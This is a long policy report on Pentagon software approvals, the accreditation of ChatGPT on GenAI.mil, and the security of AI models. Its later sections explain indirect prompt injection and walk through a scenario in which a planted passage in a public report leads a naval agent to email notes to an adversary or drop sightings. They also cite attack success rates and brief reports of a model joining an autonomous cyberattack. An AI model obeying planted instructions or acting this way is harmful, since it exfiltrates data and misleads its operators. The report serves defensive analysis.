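This does not show that skipping the checks would be safer. The applications in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype were checked too little, while the drone swarm's checks are late and out of date. A good reform would reduce one problem without making the other worse.

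### Reforms that speed up updates

Reformers have been trying since about 2013 to replace occasional approvals with continuous checks, and the Pentagon formally required continuous monitoring in 2014. Officials were still trying to overhaul the process in 2025, when Katie Arrington, then the acting CIO, announced that she was "blowing up the RMF, blowing up the ATOs."

Continuous authorization has the longest record of the current reforms. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained approval for its development process instead of for each version of its software. An official examines the team, its tools and its automated tests. Updates that pass those tests can then go into use without a new ATO. In 2024 the Pentagon set department-wide criteria that require continuous monitoring, active cyber defence and security checks throughout development.

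This mainly changes the monitor step, and Carroll judges that it has made updates significantly faster for programs that qualify. The drone swarm's manager could have used it to release patches without waiting months for a review. But it did not make a first ATO easier to get. Carroll found that nearly all claims of an "ATO in a day" or a 90-day authorization came from programs that had already built the automated tools and established a relationship with an official.

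The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, directs every part of the Pentagon to use continuous authorization strategies. It also describes the automated systems that build, test and release software as critical infrastructure and requires adversarial testing of them. This testing matters because an attacker who took over an approved development process could send malicious code to every system it serves, along a route the military already trusts. The instruction also keeps periodic tests by independent government testers, so automated evidence won't be the only check.

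### Reforms aimed at first approvals

In April 2025 Arrington signed the memo that created Software Fast Track, according to the Department of War's *Software Fast Track Initiative*. The program mainly affects the implement and assess steps. Carpenter's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) says that an outside assessor examines the software, the Pentagon approves it, and continuous monitoring follows. The assessment might include a list of the software's components and an automated search of its code, according to *SWIFT to Launch May 1* by the law firm PilieroMazza. A supplier that met the criteria could receive a provisional ATO much sooner than under the existing process.

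The Pentagon planned to publish the final framework in July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July*. In December it released a summary of industry's responses. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports, based on that summary, that legacy systems often can't work with the tools needed to produce the evidence, and that few outside assessors have both the time and the security clearances to examine classified software. Fast Track could therefore be least useful for the old systems that most need attention.

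Neither the announcements nor these reports include the number of approvals issued through Fast Track or the time they took. Arrington said in August 2025 that the Pentagon had shut down 84 redundant systems that year, which is good for security but doesn't measure approval speed.

The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Department of War announced in September 2025, is broader. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, which affect nearly every step of the RMF. The principles include automation, reciprocity and attention to "critical controls", the controls that matter most. Agreement on which controls are critical would have given the drone swarm's manager a good argument against the official's demand for several hundred at once in the select step.

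The announcement calls the RMF the "previous" framework, but the old process is still in use, since the new principles include better training for RMF practitioners. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* quotes Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, who said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking of a "three-year approval process". Carroll thinks it is too early to judge the Construct's effect. She expects it to work best for applications designed for the cloud and doubts it will help as much with drones and other equipment in the field.

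### Deadlines, waivers and shared evidence

Congress tried to change officials' incentives with section 1521 of the defense act for fiscal 2026. The section introduces "mandatory timelines" for authorizing officials' work on cloud-hosted systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to Carroll, it also requires procedures for expedited review and appeal, written reasons for delays, and biannual reports to Congress on ATO decisions and denials. She calls it the only reform that directly changes who is accountable for delay.

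Section 1521 mostly affects the authorize step. The House's draft let the Pentagon's CIO decide how long the time limits would be, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed*. The section's effect therefore depends heavily on how the Pentagon carries it out. There is no evidence yet that approvals have become faster, though the reports to Congress might supply some of the missing data. The section focuses on the cloud, so it would also leave out much of the drone swarm. The act separately requires faster review of software and hardware products seeking an ATO, according to AFCEA, a defence and communications association, and that might help with the swarm.

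A deadline can lead an official with hundreds of systems and no additional staff to read less carefully or refuse anything unfamiliar. Congress may still want to go further for AI. A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require a framework for rapidly securing, authorizing and deploying AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms.

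The Pentagon has moved from encouraging reciprocity towards requiring it. Its 2024 playbook encouraged officials to reuse one another's assessments and to take disputes to the CIO. The defense act for fiscal 2025 then required the Pentagon to write a policy under which officials must accept security analysis that another part of the military had already authorized. Under the September 2026 instruction, authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity".

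The instruction took effect after Carroll's paper came out, so her criticism of weak reciprocity rules is partly out of date. But it might not have helped the drone swarm, because the rule covers machine-readable evidence from approved software platforms and factories, and the manager had submitted static documents. It also leaves the intelligence agencies' powers unchanged. Someone new may have to enforce it, because Kirsten Davies, the CIO who signed the instruction, moved to the White House in November, as DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026).

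Hegseth's January strategy took a more direct approach by creating a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that aren't in law. He said the same month that delays over ATOs were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In principle, the board could affect any step, since individual organizations choose many of the templates and extra controls, but it couldn't cancel the duties in FISMA. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove some barriers and credit the strategy with much of the progress, but they don't name an ATO that the board sped up. They also point out that waivers can't make up for a shortage of engineers and testers. A waiver could have reduced paperwork for the drone swarm's manager, but the assessor would still have lacked experience with AI.

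### AI in the approval process

The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that write approval documents. Stanley said that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now "type out massive pages of documents every time". This would mostly speed up the implement step, when the contractor gathers evidence, and it might prevent omissions like the missing document that got the drone swarm's package sent back. Stanley described a pilot and hoped for shorter timelines, but gave no results.

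Paperwork can improve without the software becoming more secure. Carroll reports that overworked officials treat complete, familiar-looking documents as a sign of a careful program. This is somewhat useful as long as careless contractors find it hard to produce a convincing package. If an agent can write several hundred polished descriptions of controls in an afternoon, officials will no longer learn much about the contractor from the quality of those descriptions. The agents would be more useful if they drew their answers from the system's real settings and scan results, and if somebody checked a sample against the running software.

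The September instruction already treats code written by AI as "unverified input" and leaves developers fully accountable for it, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). It would make sense to apply the same rule to approval documents written by AI.

The Army plans to let companies submit code for AI scanning in an isolated environment, even before they have a contract (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). The service is due to start on October 23 and would move part of the assess step to the start of the process. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting CIO, said success would mean that a company could log in, submit code and get a "green check mark" within minutes. Officials said some larger programs could take months to move their code into the Army's systems.

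Chiulli's "minutes" are a target. The Army can probably scan code that quickly, and a company that learns about a flaw before it has a contract can fix it more cheaply. But a scan can't determine who will use the software, what data they will give it or what else it will connect to, and these questions are central to an ATO. Even if the drone swarm passed a scan in ten minutes, officials might still refuse to accept the risk of flying it with raw intelligence on board.

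### CSET's five recommendations

Carroll first recommends publishing which official covers which kind of system and which controls are critical. The drone swarm's manager could then find the right official quickly and put clear requirements in the contract. Carroll compares this to cryptography, where experts publish their methods and keep only the keys secret. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because an attacker might infer from a list of critical controls which protections receive less attention. For general standards, that is probably an acceptable risk, since the present secrecy delays programs by months.

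Carroll next proposes requiring all approval evidence in a machine-readable format that NIST has developed, so that officials' tools can read it without anyone retyping it. She rejects the alternative of letting each official keep different forms and having AI translate between them, because the AI would make more mistakes where requirements are ambiguous or conflict.

Carroll also wants every program to pay for automated AI red teams. Once a system met its critical controls, the red teams would attack it continuously, and officials would stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist. Carroll admits that the AI could be inaccurate, that people might trust it too readily or stop thinking for themselves, and that programs would need safeguards to keep it from turning against the systems it tests. She replies that many assessors already rely on checklists without understanding the technology.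 That is a fair criticism of the current process, but it doesn't show that AI red teams would be good enough to replace it. GAO's 2018 review of weapons also showed that finding flaws doesn't mean they get fixed.

The riskiest recommendation is an AI agent that would collect security assessments from across the government and pass new warnings to each system's red team. If researchers found a flaw in a cloud service, the agent would immediately warn the drone swarm's program. But the agent would need access to a huge collection of known weaknesses, making it an exceptionally attractive target. Carroll wants a joint task force to oversee the agent and a trial on unclassified, low-impact systems first. She would permanently exclude nuclear command and control systems.

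Finally, she recommends making reciprocity automatic for defined kinds of systems. An ATO from one official would let every service use the system, unless it was on a "no list" of especially sensitive missions and platforms. The Army and Navy could then have used the drone swarm as soon as the Air Force approved it. The danger is that a mistake by the approving official would spread to the other services just as quickly. She also proposes stronger incentives for programs, such as contract payments for fixing flaws quickly and security records that follow managers and contractors to their next jobs.

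Carroll relies on the AI red teams to catch such mistakes. She rates automatic reciprocity as easy for policymakers and the red teams as hard, even though reciprocity depends heavily on the red teams. If the Pentagon introduced only automatic reciprocity, it would reuse approvals more widely without the continuous testing that is supposed to make this safe.

She does not go as far as the Defense Innovation Board, which proposed letting companies skip approval before deployment and pay if something went wrong. A fine can't recover stolen secrets or undo deaths. As another compromise, Kane and Chaudhry suggest making provisional security approval the default for AI models that change quickly. They would pair it with a separate test of whether the model does its job, which a faster ATO process could not replace.

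### Britain's Secure by Design

In July 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation, its nearest equivalent to the ATO, with Secure by Design. Under accreditation, a specialist outside the project reviewed its security and decided whether to approve it. Secure by Design instead makes the senior person in charge of the project responsible for its cyber risk, from the early plans until the system leaves service, and requires the project team to manage that risk continuously.

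Under Britain's approach, the drone swarm's manager would not have had to search for an authorizing official or wait in the queue. The person with the power to accept the risk would also have cared about getting the drones to the troops. But that person might accept too much risk to meet a deadline, which is why the Pentagon keeps the two jobs separate. Britain therefore relies more on project leaders understanding security, and on someone independent being able to challenge them.

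Some evidence suggests that the change has been difficult. In 2025 the ministry published a "problem book" in which it asked researchers and industry for help with unresolved questions about Secure by Design, including how to give enough people the necessary skills. The Pentagon would face the same shortage if it copied the British approach, because its assessors already lack some of those skills. The problem book doesn't measure results, so it doesn't show whether British military software is safer or reaches users sooner than under accreditation.

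## What an approval shows about an AI model

When ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, the Pentagon had approved it for controlled unclassified information (CUI). The approval is good evidence that what staff type into ChatGPT stays inside a government environment, but much weaker evidence about what ChatGPT will do with that material.

Officials can approve an AI tool at three levels. Hosting approval covers the cloud service that runs the model, including who can log in, how the service encrypts files and how quickly its operators install patches. Behaviour approval covers how the model behaves, such as whether it invents figures or follows instructions hidden in a document. System approval covers the model together with its tools, data and users.

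Suppose the clerk in the air base's supply office pastes a supplier's email into ChatGPT and asks which parts will arrive late. Hosting approval means the email shouldn't leak to the public version of ChatGPT. It doesn't cover the model's behaviour, such as whether it reads the dates correctly. If the office then connects the same model, on the same hosting, to the inbox and the ordering account, a misread date could lead to a wrong order. Only someone assessing the whole system would look for that risk.

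An authority to operate (ATO) formally covers a whole system, including the users and procedures of one mission as well as the software. But GenAI.mil's mission is almost every kind of unclassified office work. An assessor can't study everything that 1.7 million people might ask a chatbot the way they could study how a few operators will fly a drone swarm, so an approval this broad has to be based mostly on the hosting.

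### What ChatGPT's accreditation covers

On February 9, OpenAI announced the plan in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Work on a version for controlled unclassified information (CUI) began that month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In June, an OpenAI official expected that version to go live in early July, but it took almost two months longer.

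A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the preparation "arduous". The team has to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the test environment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

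ChatGPT Mil is accredited to handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) at impact level 5 (IL5), a cloud security standard. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI said data on the portal stays isolated in the government environment and that it doesn't train its public or commercial models on this data. These protections are valuable because a clerk who pastes a maintenance spreadsheet into a public chatbot has none of them.

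The NSA looked for ways ChatGPT could escape, which goes beyond ordinary hosting checks. A model can escape only by doing something, so the testers examined its behaviour to some extent. But the officials gave no results, and they didn't say whether anyone had measured how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong or follows instructions planted in a file. The delay over the summer is also hard to interpret, since the NSA may have found a serious flaw or the team may have been waiting for servers.

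IL5 also doesn't settle which unclassified data people may enter. Military Times reported that Navy guidance allows CUI on GenAI.mil but prohibits personally identifiable information and protected health information. If the supply office were on a Navy base, staff would be barred from entering the medical records on its shared drive, but the rule would depend on their obeying it. ChatGPT Mil's first features include custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular task. Each one is a slightly different system that the original testers never saw.

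Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that in early August OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, a FedRAMP-authorized service, weeks after one of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. FedRAMP assesses cloud services, and the attack didn't make the service's servers any less secure. An agency would therefore be wrong to read the authorization as a judgement on the model's conduct.

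### Why models are hard to assess

A conventional assessment compares a system with its specification. The ordering database should reject anyone without a clerk's password, so an assessor tries to log in without one. If the database blocks the login, it will normally keep doing so until somebody changes the software or its settings. The assessor can also scan for flaws that researchers have catalogued, many of which have a patch.

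A frontier model has no complete specification. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour with further training, so nobody has written a rule for what it does when a supplier's email contains something odd. Scanning the servers for known flaws won't reveal how the model will react to that email.

A model's outputs also vary, because it usually picks each next word partly at random from several likely ones. The same request can produce a correct report one day and a wrong one the next, so testers have to estimate a failure rate. If they run 100 realistic requests and see no failures, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 tests roughly one time in twenty. If half a million people each made one request a day, a 3% rate would mean 15,000 failures daily. To be equally confident that the rate was below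 one in a million, the testers would need about three million requests without a failure.

Even three million tests would cover only the kinds of request the testers thought of. An attacker can try many wordings and keep whichever works, so a low average failure rate may offer little protection.

The results can also become outdated when the supplier changes the model or its instructions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, gave an example in 2025. After xAI updated the system prompt of its Grok model (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request), Grok praised Adolf Hitler, a problem that a check of the servers would not have found.

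Gaps in assessors' expertise also weaken approvals. Carroll writes that assessors rarely have deep knowledge of all of the following: new commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the Risk Management Framework (RMF). She calls the result "compliance theater". An assessor who knows the RMF but not AI can confirm that a program has documented a defence against prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions), but will find it much harder to judge whether the defence works.

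### Testing a new model in 30 days

Hegseth's rule allows 30 days, far less than the 203 days between OpenAI's announcement and ChatGPT's launch on the portal. However, an update should take less work than a new supplier's first model.

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Navy engineering officer Sean Courtney (2026) describes a similar mismatch in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He writes that getting an ATO there routinely takes three to six months or longer. He doubts that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board will close the gap, because it deals with obstacles case by case after they arise.

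But the Pentagon may be able to meet the deadline without faster ATOs. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization. A new version of ChatGPT could therefore reach everyone on GenAI.mil under the existing hosting approval.

In that case, the deadline mostly reduces the time for testing the model's behaviour. Testers can rerun a fixed set of automated tests within days, which should catch known problems that have returned. Finding new problems takes longer, and outside researchers may not have found them either a month after a model's release.

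### The Pentagon's guidance on AI security

The July 2025 guide requires an ATO for the infrastructure that hosts a model, but not for the model itself. The model goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, in which a team examines a component and adds the evidence to the host system's approval package. For a model, this evidence includes its source, its training background, and the results of scans and security tests. The authorizing official can still require a new authorization, and the system should get one if the model changes the level of risk.

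Under the guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. Performance and security overlap in an AI model, so this division makes less sense than it does for software where the two are separate. If a model follows an instruction that an attacker planted in an email, that is both a performance failure and a security failure. The people responsible for performance and the people responsible for security could each assume that the other group had tested for this.

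An AI system that interacts with systems outside its approved boundary must also have a security agreement describing the connection. If the ordering database lay outside the boundary of the supply office's agent, someone would have to write down how the agent may use it, which is a step towards approving the whole system.

Most of the guide isn't binding. The Pentagon describes it as tailoring guidance and best practice, and each organization decides which of the suggested controls are appropriate and feasible. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though organizations should use it in their annual reviews. The duty to authorize every system is binding, but comes from a separate instruction. The guide acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much security evidence is sufficient.

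### Accelerated Mission Software

The Department of War instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* has been binding across the Pentagon since September 8, 2026. Its AI rules mostly concern software that AI helps to write. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified input, so that code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. For example, if an AI tool rewrote the part of the supply office's database that controls who may place orders, someone would have to review and approve the change.

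Some military programmers already work this way. Kurt Jarvis, chief technology officer of the software directorate at the Air Force Sustainment Center, compared AI to a new intern and said he hadn't changed the quality checks that code must pass, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. Keeping the checks is sensible, but AI can give a reviewer thousands of lines of code in an hour, far more than an intern can.

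Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If researchers later discovered that one version of a model tended to write faulty password checks, the Pentagon could use these records to find the affected programs.

One paragraph goes beyond coding. For each "AI-enabled capability", Pentagon organizations must assess the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. This comes close to a binding requirement for behaviour approval. But the organization that wants the tool also sets the benchmarks, so it could choose easy ones within the limits of Pentagon policy and industry standards.

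The instruction also makes the Tailoring Guide partly binding. Teams that write the Pentagon's proprietary software may use only AI tools that have formal cybersecurity approval and whose developers followed the guide's security requirements. It is unclear how a commercial supplier would prove that it followed them, because the guide leaves so much to choice. Organizations can request exceptions to any of these rules, and software built with research or early prototype funding is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

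### What Congress has ordered

The defense act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its section on AI security, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks and supply chain attacks, among other threats, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had until August 31, the day ChatGPT went live, to report to Congress on gaps in its AI security.

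Section 1512 binds the Pentagon but lets it decide what the standards contain. The section doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders can't easily tell whether either was on time or adequate. Another section gives the Pentagon a year to add AI to its cybersecurity training.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the companies that build or host its AI, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems, and then make it binding through contract rules. The framework covers model theft and the poisoning of training data as well as ordinary cybersecurity. Congress set no deadline for finishing it and told the Pentagon to weigh its benefits against how much it would slow AI development. The law places no new duties on these companies until the contract rules change.

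The framework must draw on publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as far as feasible. That could eventually give legal force to NIST's control overlays for AI. An overlay is a set of security controls selected from NIST's catalogue and adapted to one kind of technology. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five use cases, including generative AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents working together. They would give an assessor who has never worked with AI a better starting point than the full catalogue. But an overlay isn't binding on the military unless an official adopts it or a contract includes it.

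US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) focuses more on behaviour. By June 1, 2027, a team led by the Pentagon's AI office must write a standard framework for assessing models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then use it to assess every major AI system by January 1, 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or office functions, and could cause serious harm if an attacker compromised it. GenAI.mil very likely qualifies, and it will have been open for more than two years by the 2028 deadline.

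These duties are binding too, but the Pentagon decides how demanding the assessment will be. Lawfare warned that the framework could focus less on safety than the law's text suggests, but found that Congress and the Pentagon agree more closely on the cybersecurity of AI.

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 may add to these rules. By mid-October it had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House subcommittee's draft from May emphasized rapid authorization of AI models. The bill's AI provisions have no legal force until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

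### Khlaaf's criticism

Khlaaf argued in 2025 that the Pentagon was bringing in commercial models without adequate assessment. Its AI office had recently awarded contracts to four suppliers of frontier models, and she told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than these awards took. From published evaluations, she thought the models would probably fall short of the usual standard for critical military work. She also considered commercial models a much greater security threat than models built for military purposes. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need full testing, but these four were meant for "critical national security challenges".

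The Pentagon has responded to such concerns mainly by defending speed. Hegseth's strategy treated delay as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and on the day ChatGPT launched, an official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy AI faster than its adversaries could adapt. Neither statement addresses whether anyone had adequately assessed the models.

The months of work on ChatGPT are a better answer to Khlaaf's objection. Awarding a contract doesn't put a model into use, and the NSA, which is independent of OpenAI, tested ChatGPT before staff could use it. Pentagon and OpenAI officials also told Nextgov/FCW that they didn't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. Her objection is therefore weaker for the portal than for the models that reached classified networks inside products such as Maven. But she wanted independent evidence that a model was fit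 for its use as well as secure, and the public account of ChatGPT's testing is almost entirely about security.

### Who is left to do the testing

Khlaaf also cited staff cuts at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the office from 94 people to 46. He said that an internal review had found redundant functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

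The staff cuts at DOT&E probably matter little for accreditations like ChatGPT's, since DOT&E doesn't accredit cloud services. They matter more for judging whether an AI-enabled system works in realistic conditions. DOT&E set out the rules for those tests in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), about six months before it lost half its staff. According to Courtney, the manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model may score well because the answers were in its training data. Frontier models train on much of the public internet, so testers need unpublished material, which takes skilled people to write.

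The services also repeat one another's work. In one of Courtney's examples, the Air Force certifies an AI tool that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start again and wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's results. Some new testing is reasonable because ships' turbines differ from jet engines, but the services have no common standard for what counts as enough evidence, even for nearly identical uses.

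The September instruction may relieve some of the pressure, because it directs DOT&E to have testers accept automated test results when they are realistic enough, though someone still has to decide what counts as realistic for a frontier model.

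## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is indirect when the attacker puts that text in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for a military because the attacker doesn't need an account, a password or an unpatched server. Repairing a neglected network would not prevent these attacks, but it would limit what an attacker could reach afterwards.

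### One stream of text

Suppose the clerk in the air base's supply office asks the agent for the Friday report. The program that runs the agent first assembles one long text containing standing instructions from the supplier and the office, a description of the tools, and the clerk's request. When the agent opens an email, the program adds the email to the end of that text.

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. If the new text is formatted as a tool command, such as a search of the drive, the program runs it with the agent's login and adds the result to the sequence. This loop continues until the report is finished.

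Nothing in the loop reliably separates instructions from data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model does not inherently distinguish between the two and only predicts the next token.

Suppliers mark where the user's request ends and a document begins, and they train the model to give the request more weight. But the markers are part of the same input sequence as everything else, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them, which unusual wording can overcome.

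Better labels would only partly solve the problem, because office work often means acting on requests in documents. A clerk wants the agent to comply if a supplier writes that future orders for a part should use a new number, but not if the same supplier asks for a list of everything in the base's stores. Both requests come in an email, so telling them apart takes some judgement about the task and the sender.

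### Jailbreaks, poisoned data and SQL injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model out of its supplier's rules, for example to get instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may want something the rules allow, such as sending an email. A model that refuses every dangerous question could therefore still forward the clerk's inbox to a stranger. The two categories overlap somewhat, because people also use the term "direct prompt injection" when an attacker types the hostile text into the chat. Doing that on a portal open only to military staff would take an insider or a stolen account.

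Prompt injection leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas poisoned training data alters it before release. To poison the data, an attacker plants material where a developer will collect it, and every customer receives the flawed model. Deleting a malicious email can remove a prompt injection, but the developer may have to retrain a poisoned model.

Prompt injection most closely resembles SQL injection, an attack that has troubled websites for nearly thirty years and is named after SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose the supply office's ordering page builds its queries by inserting whatever a supplier types as a company name. A malicious supplier can type a "name" that contains a database command, and the database will run it.

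Programmers have a structural fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the user's input, such as a company name, separately. The database never interprets that input as a command, whatever an attacker typed. This works partly because a company name never needs to be a command, whereas the documents an AI agent reads often contain requests it should act on.

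David C warns that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection, and none exists. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat SQL injection's history. Programmers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases without protecting them.

### The confused deputy

David C recommends thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with little authority tricks into misusing its greater authority. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the system's billing file,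 which was in the protected directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

The supply office's agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier can't open the shared drive, but the agent can do so with a valid login, so every access check passes even when the agent is doing what the supplier wants. Ordinary access controls are therefore a poor defence against prompt injection unless the agent's own access is narrow.

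A programmer can fix Hardy's compiler by making it use the user's permissions for the user's files. The same fix is much harder with a model, because its output doesn't reliably show whose request it is carrying out. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and advises organizations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the organization can't tolerate the remaining risk.

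### An agent that reads public reports

A naval headquarters might use an AI agent to read several hundred public reports each morning, summarize those about a rival fleet, and email the summary to a list of officers. The risk looks low because everything the agent reads is public.

An adversary guesses what the headquarters follows and publishes a report on ship movements accurate enough for the agent to select. One passage, which a human reader would probably miss, is written for the model and describes an extra step as a normal part of the job. The agent opens the report, and the program adds the passage to the model's input. The model then produces a command to send the morning's notes to one more address. The mail server accepts the command because the agent is allowed to send mail, and the officers receive their usual summary.

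The stolen notes contain only public facts, but the adversary can tell from them which ships the headquarters is watching and which it has overlooked. If the agent's login also gave access to a shared drive, the adversary could ask the agent for the files there too.

Removing the agent's ability to send mail outside the headquarters would prevent this theft. It wouldn't stop a planted passage from making the model leave certain sightings out of the summary. The agent would do nothing unusual, and the officers would receive the flawed summary as they normally do. An officer could catch the omission by reading the original reports, but the headquarters adopted the agent to save officers that work.

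### How small rates add up

Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 500 attempts, that chance rises to more than 99%.

Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from late 2025 in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have produced about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The gap is probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others very hard, so repeating an attack on a hard one gains little. The formula therefore exaggerates how much repeated attempts help an attacker against a single target, though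 63% is still a high success rate.

A large organization also has many targets. Suppose 100,000 agents each read 20 outside documents a day. This figure and the ones that follow are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for a military. If one document in 100,000 is hostile, the agents together read 20 hostile documents a day. If 1% of those succeed, there is a successful attack about every five days on average.

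| Assumptions | Average frequency of success |
|---|---|
| As above | One every 5 days |
| One document in 10,000 is hostile | Two a day |
| 0.1% of hostile documents succeed | One every 50 days |
| 0.1% succeed, and each agent reads 2 outside documents a day | One every 500 days |

The result is proportional to each input. The Pentagon's agents probably read far fewer outside documents than the agents in the example. If the 180,000 weekly sessions reported for Agent Designer each involved 20 outside documents, there would be one successful attack about every 19 days on average. Most of those agents seem to read files that staff give them, which should make successful attacks even less frequent.

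The share of hostile documents is the least reliable input because the attacker chooses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarizes it. Successful attacks would then come in bursts, so a headquarters might see none for months and then dozens in one morning, all from the same text.

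### What tests found in 2025

In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute published tests of "agent hijacking", its term for indirect prompt injection. It placed an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces with tools such as email and banking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that red teamers wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts instead of one also raised the average success rate across a set of tasks from 57% to 80%.

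That spring Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, offering cash prizes to anyone who could make an AI agent break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results for 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%, but nearly every agent broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. In one example, a user persuaded a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. The 3% includes both direct attacks like this one and attacks through documents, so it isn't the success rate for either type.

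In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those earlier evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks. The new study used adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the defence does, and beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. A real attacker can also study a defence before choosing a method, so the higher success rates are a better estimate of what a determined opponent could achieve.

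### Anthropic's 2026 figures

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains unusually detailed results. One set comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government testers and several developers. The benchmark uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on many models. The attacks try to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or making unintended payments.

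Fable 5.1 followed the attacker's instructions 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Against the most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time, and the rate for most of the others was between 24% and 53%.

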